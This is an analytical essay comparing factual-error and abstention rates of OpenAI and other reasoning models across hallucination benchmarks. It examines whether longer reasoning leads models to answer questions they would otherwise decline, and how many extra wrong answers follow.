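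Extra attempts account for only 5 to 12 of those 32 wrong answers, depending on the order of the split. Selection can explain some of the rest, but not all. Even if o4-mini had attempted only 63 questions, as o1 did, and those had included all 36 it got right, it would still have given 27 wrong answers, compared with 16 for o1. OpenAI's explanation, that o4-mini knows less, fits its smaller number of right answers but not its extra attempts, because an equally cautious model that knows less should decline more questions.

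Results from a still weaker model show that the extra wrong answers were avoidable. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published that January, reports a PersonQA accuracy of 21.7 percent and a hallucination rate of 14.8 percent for o3-mini. The model answered far fewer questions correctly than o1, but it also gave slightly fewer wrong answers because it declined almost two thirds of the questions.

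o3-mini is also the more natural baseline for o4-mini, as the previous small model in the series. Against it, o4-mini got 14 more questions right per 100 and 33 more wrong, so about 70 percent of the net addition was wrong. This is the pattern that OpenAI described for o3. Whether o4-mini is an exception to the "more claims" explanation or an extreme example of it therefore depends on the model one compares it with.

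OpenAI's gpt-oss card, published in August 2025, lists o4-mini at 35.6 percent right and 36.1 percent wrong on PersonQA. The share of wrong answers was 12 points lower than in April, while the share of right answers was about the same. If the model had changed and the test had not, o4-mini was now declining about 12 more questions in 100 with no net loss of accuracy, so the extra answers it gave in April had added almost nothing to its accuracy. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference, and a new grader or corrected reference answers could also have produced it.

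### When is o3 the better model?

Someone choosing between the models may care less about why o3 makes more errors than about whether its extra right answers are worth them. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points. Per 100 questions on PersonQA, o3 gains 12 points over o1 from extra right answers and loses 17 × L from extra wrong ones, so it scores higher than o1 when L is below 12/17, or about 0.71. On SimpleQA, the break-even penalty is 2/7, or about 0.29.

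A penalty of 0.71 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 41 percent, which is also the share of o3's net additional PersonQA answers that were right. On SimpleQA the threshold is 22 percent. Someone who wants an answer even when it is more likely wrong than right, perhaps because it is easy to check, may prefer o3. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one, o1 is ahead by 5 points on both tests.

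These break-even penalties are less stable than they look, because OpenAI's figures for the same model change from one card to the next.

| Comparison | More right | More wrong | Wrong share of net addition | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, both models in April 2025 | 12 | 17 | 59% | 0.71 |
| PersonQA, o3 in April 2025, o1 at launch | 4 | 13 | 76% | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA, both models in April 2025 | 2 | 7 | 78% | 0.29 |
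| SimpleQA, o3 in August 2025, o1 in April 2025 | 7 | 2 | 22% | 3.5 |

OpenAI reported that o1 got 55 percent of PersonQA questions right and 20 percent wrong, both at its launch in December 2024 and in February 2025. Against that baseline, extra attempts explain only about 5 or 6 of o3's 13 additional wrong answers, and o3's extra answers look much less useful.

o1's PersonQA figures are lower in the April card than in the December card, while its SimpleQA figures are identical. An update may have made o1 more reluctant to answer questions about people without changing anything else. It is at least as likely that OpenAI reused the old SimpleQA results or changed the PersonQA test.

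(The December card also clears up a discrepancy over GPT-4o. It gives that model a PersonQA hallucination rate of 0.30, the figure Techzine reported. The 0.52 that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o in February 2025 is the December figure for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and so is the accuracy beside it, so the February column may carry the wrong label.)

The change on SimpleQA is larger still. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 0.54 and a hallucination rate of 0.46 for o3, compared with 0.49 and 0.51 in April. If o3's August figures are compared with o1's April figures, most of o3's additional answers would be right, and its error per attempt would be slightly lower than o1's. This doesn't establish that o3 was more reliable, because the results come from different dates and OpenAI did not list o1 in the August table. But a finding that a few months of updates can reverse is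 weak evidence for any general claim about reasoning models. The PersonQA result is more robust, because o3 attempted more questions and had a higher error per attempt with either set of o1 figures.

### What would settle it

The missing evidence is a record of how each model did on each question. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to use such records. They point out that a model answering 5 percent of questions with 99 percent accuracy is not necessarily better at abstaining than one answering 80 percent with 90 percent accuracy, because the second might also reach 99 percent if it gave only its surest answers. They therefore compare models at matched coverage, where both answer the same share of the questions.

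For PersonQA, this would mean ranking o3's 92 answers by confidence and discarding the 29 least confident. If at most 16 of the remaining 63 were wrong, o3 would be at least as reliable as o1 when answering the same number of questions. That requires at least 17 of the discarded answers to be wrong, compared with about 10 if the discarded answers were chosen at random. o3's confidence would therefore have to identify wrong answers better than chance, but it could still be far from perfect.

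The result could depend on how one measures confidence. Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on three sets of questions. They found that 59 percent of the withheld answers would have been wrong when they ranked answers by the probability the model had assigned to its own words. The figure was 85 percent when they used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers disagree in meaning. Those percentages also depend on how often the models were wrong overall, so they don't carry over to o3. The researchers also found that training a model purely for accuracy often weakened its confidence signals, which is a reason not to assume that o3 would pass.

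They also compared a model's answers to each question before and after it could abstain, counting the wrong answers it corrected, the right answers that became wrong and the answers it withheld. For o1 and o3, the most useful counts would be the questions o3 got wrong that o1 had declined, and those it got wrong that o1 had answered correctly. If nearly all of o3's additional errors were on questions o1 had declined, extra answering would explain the gap. A large number of errors on questions o1 had answered correctly would mean that o3 had become less reliable on things o1 knew.

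Each model would have to answer every question several times, because the same model sometimes gets a question right in one run and wrong in another. Making o1 answer the questions it declined would also help. If o1 got about as many of them right as o3 did, then o3's extra right answers would come from guessing more often rather than knowing more.

Only OpenAI can run these comparisons on PersonQA, since the questions are private. Outsiders have the SimpleQA questions, but o1 declined only about 9 percent of them, so there are far fewer extra answers to study than on PersonQA. Outsiders would also need access to both models, and OpenAI's web copy of the o3 system card now has a notice that the system is no longer in production.

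## Do longer answers have a higher error rate, or only more claims?

A test with one short answer per question cannot show whether o3 also makes more claims per answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 gives figures on this from a test on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The test covered two reasoning models, o3 and gpt-5-thinking, and the ordinary chat models of the same generations, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main.

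The first three columns below come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the card. The last two are calculated from them, because an answer with c correct claims and a claim-level error rate of e has c / (1 − e) claims in total.

| | Claim-level error rate | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | All claims per answer | False claims per answer |
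|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 0.34 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.63 |

The derived columns are approximate, particularly if OpenAI averaged the error rates of individual answers instead of pooling all the claims.

o3 made about 13 percent more claims per answer than GPT-4o, and almost exactly the same share of them were false. It therefore made about 11 percent more false claims per answer, and the extra claims account for the whole of that difference. Here the "more claims" explanation works as well as it possibly could.

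But it works for a different pair of models from the two in OpenAI's April remark, o3 and o1. The chart doesn't include o1. OpenAI also gave no sample size, so the 1.4-point gap in the share of answers with a major error could be noise.

In the GPT-5 generation, the reasoning model again made more claims than the ordinary one, by about 15 percent, but its claim-level error rate was less than half the ordinary model's. So the model that made more claims did not have a higher error rate in either generation. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 70 percent fewer false claims per answer and nearly as many correct ones. It made somewhat fewer claims overall, but that explains only 7 to 21 percent of the drop in false claims, depending on whether the calculation changes the number of claims or the error rate first.

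### Why so few answers contain a major error

Only 22 percent of o3's answers contain a major error. If o3 makes 1.12 false claims per answer, the formula for independent errors, 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, predicts a much higher share.

| | Predicted share of answers with an error | Observed share with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 48% | 11.6% |

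Part of the mismatch arises because OpenAI counts only answers with major errors and leaves out those with only minor ones. If errors were independent and every answer had the average number of claims, about 22 percent of o3's errors and about 14 percent of gpt-5-thinking's would have to be major to produce the observed figures.

Errors also cluster within answers. If every error were major, o3's faulty answers would have to contain an average of 5.1 false claims each. Those from gpt-5-thinking would have to contain 7.1, and its answers average only 7.5 claims in total, so nearly everything in a faulty answer would be false. That is hard to believe, so many of the errors must be minor.

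Answers also vary in length, but the formula uses only the average. Suppose half of o3's answers had 2 claims and the other half 15.6. The average would still be 8.8, but the predicted share of answers with an error would fall from 70 to 56 percent. OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to separate these effects, such as the claim-level rate for major errors alone.

### Without web browsing

The tie between o3 and GPT-4o doesn't hold on LongFact and FActScore prompts, which OpenAI also used to test the models without browsing. The claim-level error rates come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

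| | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |

A claim by o3 was between four and seven times as likely to be false as a claim by GPT-4o. o4-mini did even worse than o3 on biographies, with an error rate of 37.7 percent. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* reprints a passage from Nature that makes the same comparison for the objects prompts, where GPT-4o did better than even GPT-5. The grader was o3 itself, but bias is unlikely to explain the gap.

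Making more claims can't directly produce a result like this, because the measure already divides by the number of claims. So on these prompts, o3's claims were less reliable, and perhaps also more numerous. But reasoning doesn't always make claims less reliable. gpt-5-thinking did slightly worse than gpt-5-main on LongFact and clearly better on biographies.

Browsing probably explains part of the difference from the ChatGPT prompts. With browsing, o3's error rate on biographies fell from 24.2 to 5.7 percent, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On the LongFact prompts it fell much less, to 4.5 percent for concepts and 5.1 percent for objects. OpenAI gave no browsing figures for GPT-4o on these prompts, so it's unclear how much of the gap browsing closes.

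Length could still matter indirectly. If o3 wrote much longer biographies than GPT-4o, it may have run out of facts it could recall reliably about each person and added ones it recalled less reliably. OpenAI didn't publish the number of claims per answer for these prompts, but a study of GPT-4o gives some idea of how large such an effect can be.

### What length does to precision

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, and measured precision (the share of supported claims). In biographies, precision fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

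So longer answers have a higher error rate, but they contain more false claims mainly because they make more claims. Each claim in a 500-word biography is 1.7 times as likely to be false as one in a 100-word biography. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography also has five times as many claims, and therefore eight to nine times as many false ones. This implies an error rate of 10.5 percent for the text after the first 100 words, compared with 5.5 percent for a 100-word biography.

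The measured decline may be partly an artefact of how claims were checked. The checking system looks for a claim on Wikipedia, then makes one Google search, and counts the claim as an error if neither supports it. Long biographies presumably contain more obscure details, which are harder to find support for even when they are true. The system agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89 percent of 786 claims.

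Even at face value, the effect of length is far too small to explain o3's results without browsing. When GPT-4o's answers were five times as long, its error rate was 1.7 times as high on biographies and 1.6 times as high on other subjects. o3's error rate was more than four times GPT-4o's on biographies and about seven times GPT-4o's on LongFact. If GPT-4o had written 13 percent more claims on the ChatGPT prompts, the same relationship would predict a rise in its error rate from 12.9 to only about 13.4 percent. o3's rate on those prompts was slightly lower, at 12.7 percent.

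A test in Arabic gave a similar result. In *HalluScore* (2026), which uses questions chosen to provoke hallucination, o3's answers averaged about five words and its factual hallucination rate was above 80 percent. GPT-5's answers averaged about eight words and its rate was 25 percent. Long answers therefore can't explain o3's high rate on this test. Length did matter for partial errors, since models such as Claude Opus that wrote longer answers and got fewer of them completely wrong had more that were partly wrong.

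#### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. One, suggested by Min and colleagues, was that early errors cause later ones. To test it, Zhao and colleagues put an error, such as a wrong birth date, into the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the next sentence fell only from 92.0 to 91.5 percent, and precision across everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8 to 91.2 percent. In biographies without an inserted error, a claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the claim just before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect didn't extend to later claims.

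This correlation is weaker evidence against clustering than it seems, because it compares each claim with the average for its own biography and so leaves out differences between biographies. If GPT-4o gets half the claims about an obscure judge wrong and none about a film star, the errors are heavily clustered, but the correlation can still be close to zero. Such differences probably explain why the share of faulty answers is so far below the formula's prediction.

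Zhao and colleagues tested another possible cause, the amount of text the model has to keep track of. They had GPT-4o write a section of varying length on a person's early life, then 200 words on the person's career. Precision in the career section stayed between 92.3 and 92.5 percent however long the first section was.

The remaining explanation was what they call facts exhaustion, in which the model first states the details it is most likely to get right, then moves on to less reliable ones. They compared 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, with 400 words split between two topics. Splitting the text raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points. In one case, a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru correctly stated that he served as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010, while the 200-word version put his appointment in 2009.

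The experiment on topics doesn't measure the model's knowledge directly, and all of the evidence comes from one ordinary model. Still, the explanation is plausible, and in long answers it is the equivalent of using a lower confidence threshold on short questions.

### Two reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Few studies report both precision and the number of claims for reasoning and ordinary models. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports both for two pairs of open models, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ 32B, on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. The first two columns below are averages over the six sets. The last two are estimates, found by dividing the number of supported claims by the precision for each set and averaging the results.

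| | Precision | Supported claims per answer | All claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | 55 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 59 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | 42 | 20 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 70 | 43 |

QwQ behaves roughly as OpenAI said o3 did, making both more supported claims and more unsupported ones than Qwen 2.5. It makes about 28 more claims per answer, but only about 5 of these are supported. The higher number of claims accounts for 59 to 75 percent of the increase in unsupported claims, again depending on the order of the calculation, and lower precision accounts for the rest.

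R1 doesn't fit the explanation well. It makes only about 7 percent more claims than V3, and fewer of them are supported on every one of the six sets. The extra claims explain about a quarter of the increase in unsupported claims. If R1 differed only in making more claims, it would still make the supported claims that V3 made, so something else must have changed. R1 may have lost some knowledge, or it may be less selective about which claims it includes.

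GPT-4o, judging overall quality, still preferred R1's answers to V3's 55 percent of the time and QwQ's to Qwen 2.5's 68 percent of the time. Training on judgements like these could reward detail that is mostly wrong.

These error rates are high because the prompts are hard and because the rates include unsupported claims, which are not necessarily false. No person checked the results. The automatic checker may be harsher on R1 than on V3, since R1's claims might be more obscure, but it would have to be much harsher to reverse the result.

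### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives partial claim counts for closed models. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers, and the instructions require the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims. Another language model judges the answers and opens the cited sources in full, including PDF files. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source can't be found or doesn't support what the tested model attributed to it. For programming questions, it instead judges the whole answer, looking for invented packages and functions.

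This standard is demanding. On questions about research papers, GPT-5.2 with thinking switched on cited a bad source for 28 percent of its claims, but 74 percent failed on content. Many of those claims may be true but missing from the source the model named. The overall rates are therefore high. In the February 2026 results, the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average rate of 30 percent, compared with 60 percent without web search.

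Thinking lowered the average rate from 71.8 to 64.8 percent for GPT-5 and from 58.8 to 53.8 percent for GPT-5.2. It did not help DeepSeek's model, whose rate was 76.8 percent with thinking and 75.8 percent without. The GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek comparisons isolate the effect of thinking better than most, because each compares two modes of the same model.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model for the legal questions. The last column is the number of checked claims multiplied by the hallucination rate.

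| Legal questions | Reasoning effort | Claims checked | Hallucination rate | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 1,449 | 28.8% | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |

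Claude Opus 4.5 made more claims at higher effort, with almost the same error rate, so the number of hallucinated claims among those checked rose by about 19 percent. It also cited 46 percent more distinct sources. This looks like the pattern in o3 and GPT-4o on ChatGPT prompts, except that here both sets of answers come from the same model.

For GPT-5.2, switching thinking on raised the number of claims and lowered the error rate by much more. It is less certain that its answers contained fewer false claims in total, because the limit of five makes it unclear how long they were. At high effort, GPT-5.2 would have had to write 1.8 times as many claims as it did without thinking to produce the same number of false ones, and the published counts don't rule that out.

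Fan and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning write longer and more detailed answers, "which creates more risks for hallucinations". Longer answers do contain more errors in total, but length alone doesn't explain why the error rate per claim stops falling, unless the extra details are also less certain, as in GPT-4o's biographies.

Unlike the biographies, HalluHard does show errors carrying over. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation, and in the subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate tended to rise from one answer to the next. A model can apparently recover from a wrong birth date in its own text and still repeat an invented court case in later answers.

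### The same explanation for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a test of GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-5.5 tends to make more factual claims per answer.

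The card doesn't include the number of additional claims, but we can estimate it. When errors are rare and independent, the share of answers with an error is roughly the number of claims per answer multiplied by the claim-level error rate. Suppose "23% more likely to be correct" means that the claim-level error rate fell by 23 percent. If the share of answers with an error fell by only 3 percent, GPT-5.5 would be making about 0.97 / 0.77 = 1.26 times as many claims per answer.

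Errors are probably not rare in conversations selected for errors, which lowers the estimate somewhat. If 90 percent of GPT-5.4's answers contained an error, about 16 percent more claims would be enough.

OpenAI's wording is also a problem. Literally, it means the share of correct claims grew by 23 percent, for instance from 70 to 86 percent. In that example, the share of false claims would have fallen by more than half, and answers would have needed roughly twice as many claims for the share of faulty answers to stay nearly the same. The literal reading is impossible if more than 81 percent of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, because the new share would exceed 100 percent. OpenAI most likely meant that claims were 23 percent less likely to be false, but it should have given the two rates.

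The same figures could also arise without GPT-5.5 making more claims. If GPT-5.4 made an average of four false claims in each faulty answer and GPT-5.5 makes about 3.2, with the same number of claims per answer, the claim-level error rate falls by 23 percent and the share of faulty answers by 3 percent. This would be possible if errors cluster in the same answers, and only the claim counts could show whether this explanation or OpenAI's is right.

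Answer lengths elsewhere in the card offer little support for an increase of a quarter in the number of claims. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average answer on HealthBench, a test of health advice, grew from 2,275 to 2,313 characters, or less than 2 percent, and on the version for clinicians it grew by 15 percent. This doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation, because the prompts are different and an answer can contain more claims without getting longer.

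In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that making more claims raises the chance of at least one error, but he was unsure whether the result showed a general improvement. A sample of conversations in which older models failed slightly favors any new model, because it includes the older models' unlucky mistakes but not the new model's.

### What OpenAI reports now

OpenAI's system cards do not use a single measure of error. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one error. It uses three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations users had flagged, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions. On all three sets, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The smaller GPT-5.6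 Luna had error rates more than 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on the high-stakes questions and about 30 percent lower on the other two sets.

OpenAI ran its safety tests for that update at the lowest reasoning settings, so long thinking can't explain the improvement. Longer answers don't seem to explain it either. Sol's answers on HealthBench were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, although they were 4 percent longer on the clinicians' version.

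OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again omitted the claim-level error rate. It went back to using only flagged conversations and reported how often an answer contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second, most of all when it had little time to reason.

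Counting how often models repeat a specific error helps compare models that write different amounts. Adding ten unrelated facts to an answer gives a model ten more chances to be wrong, but hardly changes its chance of repeating that error. A model can still avoid the error by leaving the subject out, and the measure can't detect new errors.

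## Does thinking longer make a model answer questions it would have declined?

o3 and o1 differ in their training, in what they know and in how long they think, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Many newer reasoning models have a setting for how long they think. Changing it leaves the model's stored knowledge exactly as it was, so if the model then answers more questions, the cause is the extra thinking or the setting itself.

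Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested this in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, which they later extended to 14 reasoning models and three sets of questions. With longer thinking, several models answered questions they had previously declined, and most of those answers were wrong. Others showed no clear change, and a few declined more questions.

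### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. FACTS Parametric covers things people commonly look up, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". FRAMES questions often require combining facts, for example to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. No model could search the web. The prompt told most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80 percent of questions under that prompt, so those two got prompts that didn't mention abstaining.

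OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have named effort levels, while Gemini and Claude accept a budget of tokens (words or pieces of words). For the open DeepSeek and Qwen models, the researchers added "Wait" each time a model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times.

| Model | Change in thinking | Change in wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | low to high effort | +25 points |
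| GPT-5 mini | low to high effort | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | low to high effort | +12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | larger token budget | +10 |
| GPT-5 | low to high effort | +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | "Wait" appended | more than −12 |

Most models' accuracy barely improved, even when they thought about ten times as long. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed around 52 percent. At low effort, it got 41.4 percent of questions right and 14.9 percent wrong. With more thinking, wrong answers rose by 9 points, so right answers must have risen by only 2 or 3 points for the F-score to hold steady. So roughly four in five of the net extra answers were wrong, much like o3's extra answers on the same test.

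A rate measured on 800 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could explain part of Grok-3 mini's decrease but not the large increases.

For some models, the wording of the prompt mattered more than reasoning effort. When the prompt didn't invite Qwen3-8B to abstain, its wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA was above 90 percent, compared with 30 percent under the usual prompt.

### Where the new wrong answers came from

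Zhao and colleagues also compared each model's responses to the same question at two levels of thinking, a comparison that is missing for o1 and o3. When gpt-oss-20b answered a SimpleQA question wrongly only at high effort, it had declined that question at low effort in 95.0 percent of cases and answered it correctly in the other 5 percent. By contrast, when Grok-3 mini's wrong answers disappeared at high effort, 93.1 percent became abstentions and 6.9 percent became right answers.

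These percentages are less conclusive than they seem. A new wrong answer can only come from a question the model previously answered correctly or declined. If the model got very few questions right, nearly all of those questions are ones it declined. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 3.3 percent of SimpleQA correctly and declined 66.7 percent, so declined questions made up 95 percent of those it didn't get wrong. If longer thinking turned a random selection of these into errors, about 95 percent of the new errors would come from declined questions, even without any special tendency to answer questions the model had declined.

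The same may be largely true of gpt-oss-20b, but the study shows its abstention rate only in a chart. The published numbers allow a comparison for two other models.

| Model and test | New wrong answers that were previously abstentions | Abstentions among responses that weren't wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 76.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | over 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5 mini, FRAMES | over 70% | 32% |

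In all three cases, declined questions account for more of the new errors than expected by chance. On FRAMES, when GPT-5 mini thought longer, it was at least five times as likely to give a wrong answer to a question it had previously declined as to one it had previously got right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, the ratio was about 2.5.

Wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 points while its accuracy hardly changed, so its abstentions must have fallen by nearly 25 points, whatever their share was at the start. This means the model attempted many more questions. The 95.0 percent figure shows only that it seldom lost a right answer when it did so.

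The 93.1 percent figure for Grok-3 mini has the same weakness, since a model that got a question wrong often doesn't know the answer and can then improve only by declining. Some of the changes would also happen by chance, even if effort stayed the same.

### What the extra thinking contained

To see why gpt-oss-20b answered more, Zhao and colleagues read some of its chains of thought. One question asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AI association AAAI, which was in 1993. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain and declined. At high effort, it considered 2008 and 2004, then wrote "maybe in 2005". It then wrote as if it remembered a fellows list and a CV with that date, until it was "fairly sure it's 2005".

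The researchers call this confirmation bias. The model had no list of fellows to consult. A plausible mechanical explanation is that it predicts each word from the text so far, including its own guesses. Once "2005" has appeared several times, a sentence confirming that year becomes more likely, and the model then uses that sentence as evidence in its next step.

A FRAMES question asked for the villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years before it. gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low effort, but at high effort it assumed the wrong release year, chose the wrong earlier game and invented an alien ship called "The Ark" as its villain. It considered the right pair of games, from 2012 and 2022, but rejected them because "2022 is not 10 years prior". Hand-picked examples like this show that the pattern exists, but not how many of the new errors it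 explains. Zhao and colleagues leave the underlying cause to future work.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more questions with a larger thinking budget because it had room to finish thinking. With a budget of 256 tokens, it often ran out before it finished and replied "I don't know", so these abstentions weren't a sign of caution. When asked about the size of a bond in a 2006 court case, it declined to answer at 256 tokens. At 512, it claimed that several news outlets agreed on $2 million, though it had no access to them and the reference answer was $3,000.

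Gemini 2.5 Pro more often answered even when its thinking was cut short, so extra thinking helped it on FRAMES. Doubling its thinking budget from 256 to 512 tokens eliminated some wrong answers, and 71.5 percent of those became correct.

Extra computation can also make a model answer fewer questions. Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question 15 times and took the most common answer. All five gave fewer wrong answers, mostly because they abstained more. Wrong guesses probably vary from one attempt to the next, which makes "I don't know" more likely to be the most common answer.

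### What thinking can't add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more thinking did so little for accuracy. Let A be the correct answer to a question, M the trained model, T everything it writes while thinking and R its final response. Without a search tool, the thinking depends on the truth only through what training stored in the model, and the response depends on it only through the thinking. A standard result called the data-processing inequality then gives

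I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M),

where I(A; X) is the amount of information that X carries about A. Each step can lose information about the answer but cannot create any.

A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers, accuracy can be at most

(I(A; M) + log 2) / log m.

The wrong-answer rate is the attempt rate minus accuracy, so it must be at least the attempt rate minus this limit. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers and the model has no information about which is correct. The limit is then 10 percent. If the model answers 30 percent of such questions, at least 20 percent of all of them get wrong answers, and if it answers 90 percent, at least 80 percent do. (The limit is generous, since random guessing would be right only 0.1 percent of the time.)

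The argument covers only what follows if longer thinking leads to more answers. It isn't a prediction that this will happen, as Zhao and colleagues say. It also doesn't establish how much of the stored information a model can use after thinking briefly. If a fact is stored but hard to retrieve, the limit is high and more thinking could still raise accuracy.

In a test of the role of information, GPT-5 mini received 200 hard questions from BrowseComp-Plus, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning effort raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and lowered the wrong-answer rate from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens, but accuracy did not change and the wrong-answer rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

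### Thinking as an aid to recall

Two studies from Google and the Technion in Israel seem to suggest the opposite, since they found that thinking helps models recall simple facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions were reversed, for example which band first played at a certain club instead of where Oasis first played.

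GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but couldn't recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking. In models built for thinking, turning on thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, but only 5 to 20 percent of facts that weren't stored. This is roughly what we'd expect from the information limit, because thinking helped mostly with facts the models had stored.

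In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent, so some of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. The gain grew with length up to about 2,048 tokens and then shrank.

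The content of the thinking also helps, because recalling related facts can lead a model to the right answer. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong tenth king of Nepal, but it got the answer right when its thinking listed the kings in order. Recalling false facts can likewise lead to a wrong answer. On the same version of SimpleQA, 41.4 percent of chains of thought whose facts were all correct led to a right answer, compared with 26.4 percent of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions explain part of this difference, because they produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap when they compared chains of thought for the same question.

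Neither study measured whether models became more willing to answer. Calderon and colleagues' scores excluded the rare responses that did not attempt an answer. The other study mainly measured whether at least one of up to 100 answers was right, so wrong answers carried no penalty.

The recall studies mostly compare thinking with no thinking, while the Singapore study's main experiment compares some thinking with more. Zhao and colleagues also compared thinking with little or no thinking. The SimpleQA results, with abstentions calculated by subtraction, help reconcile the findings.

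| | Right, thinking off → on | Wrong, off → on | Declined, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4% | 24.5 → 14.9% | 55.4 → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1% | 82.4 → 40.6% | 2.6 → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4% | 29.1 → 48.1% | 58.3 → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9% | 37.5 → 46.3% | 39.5 → 27.8% |
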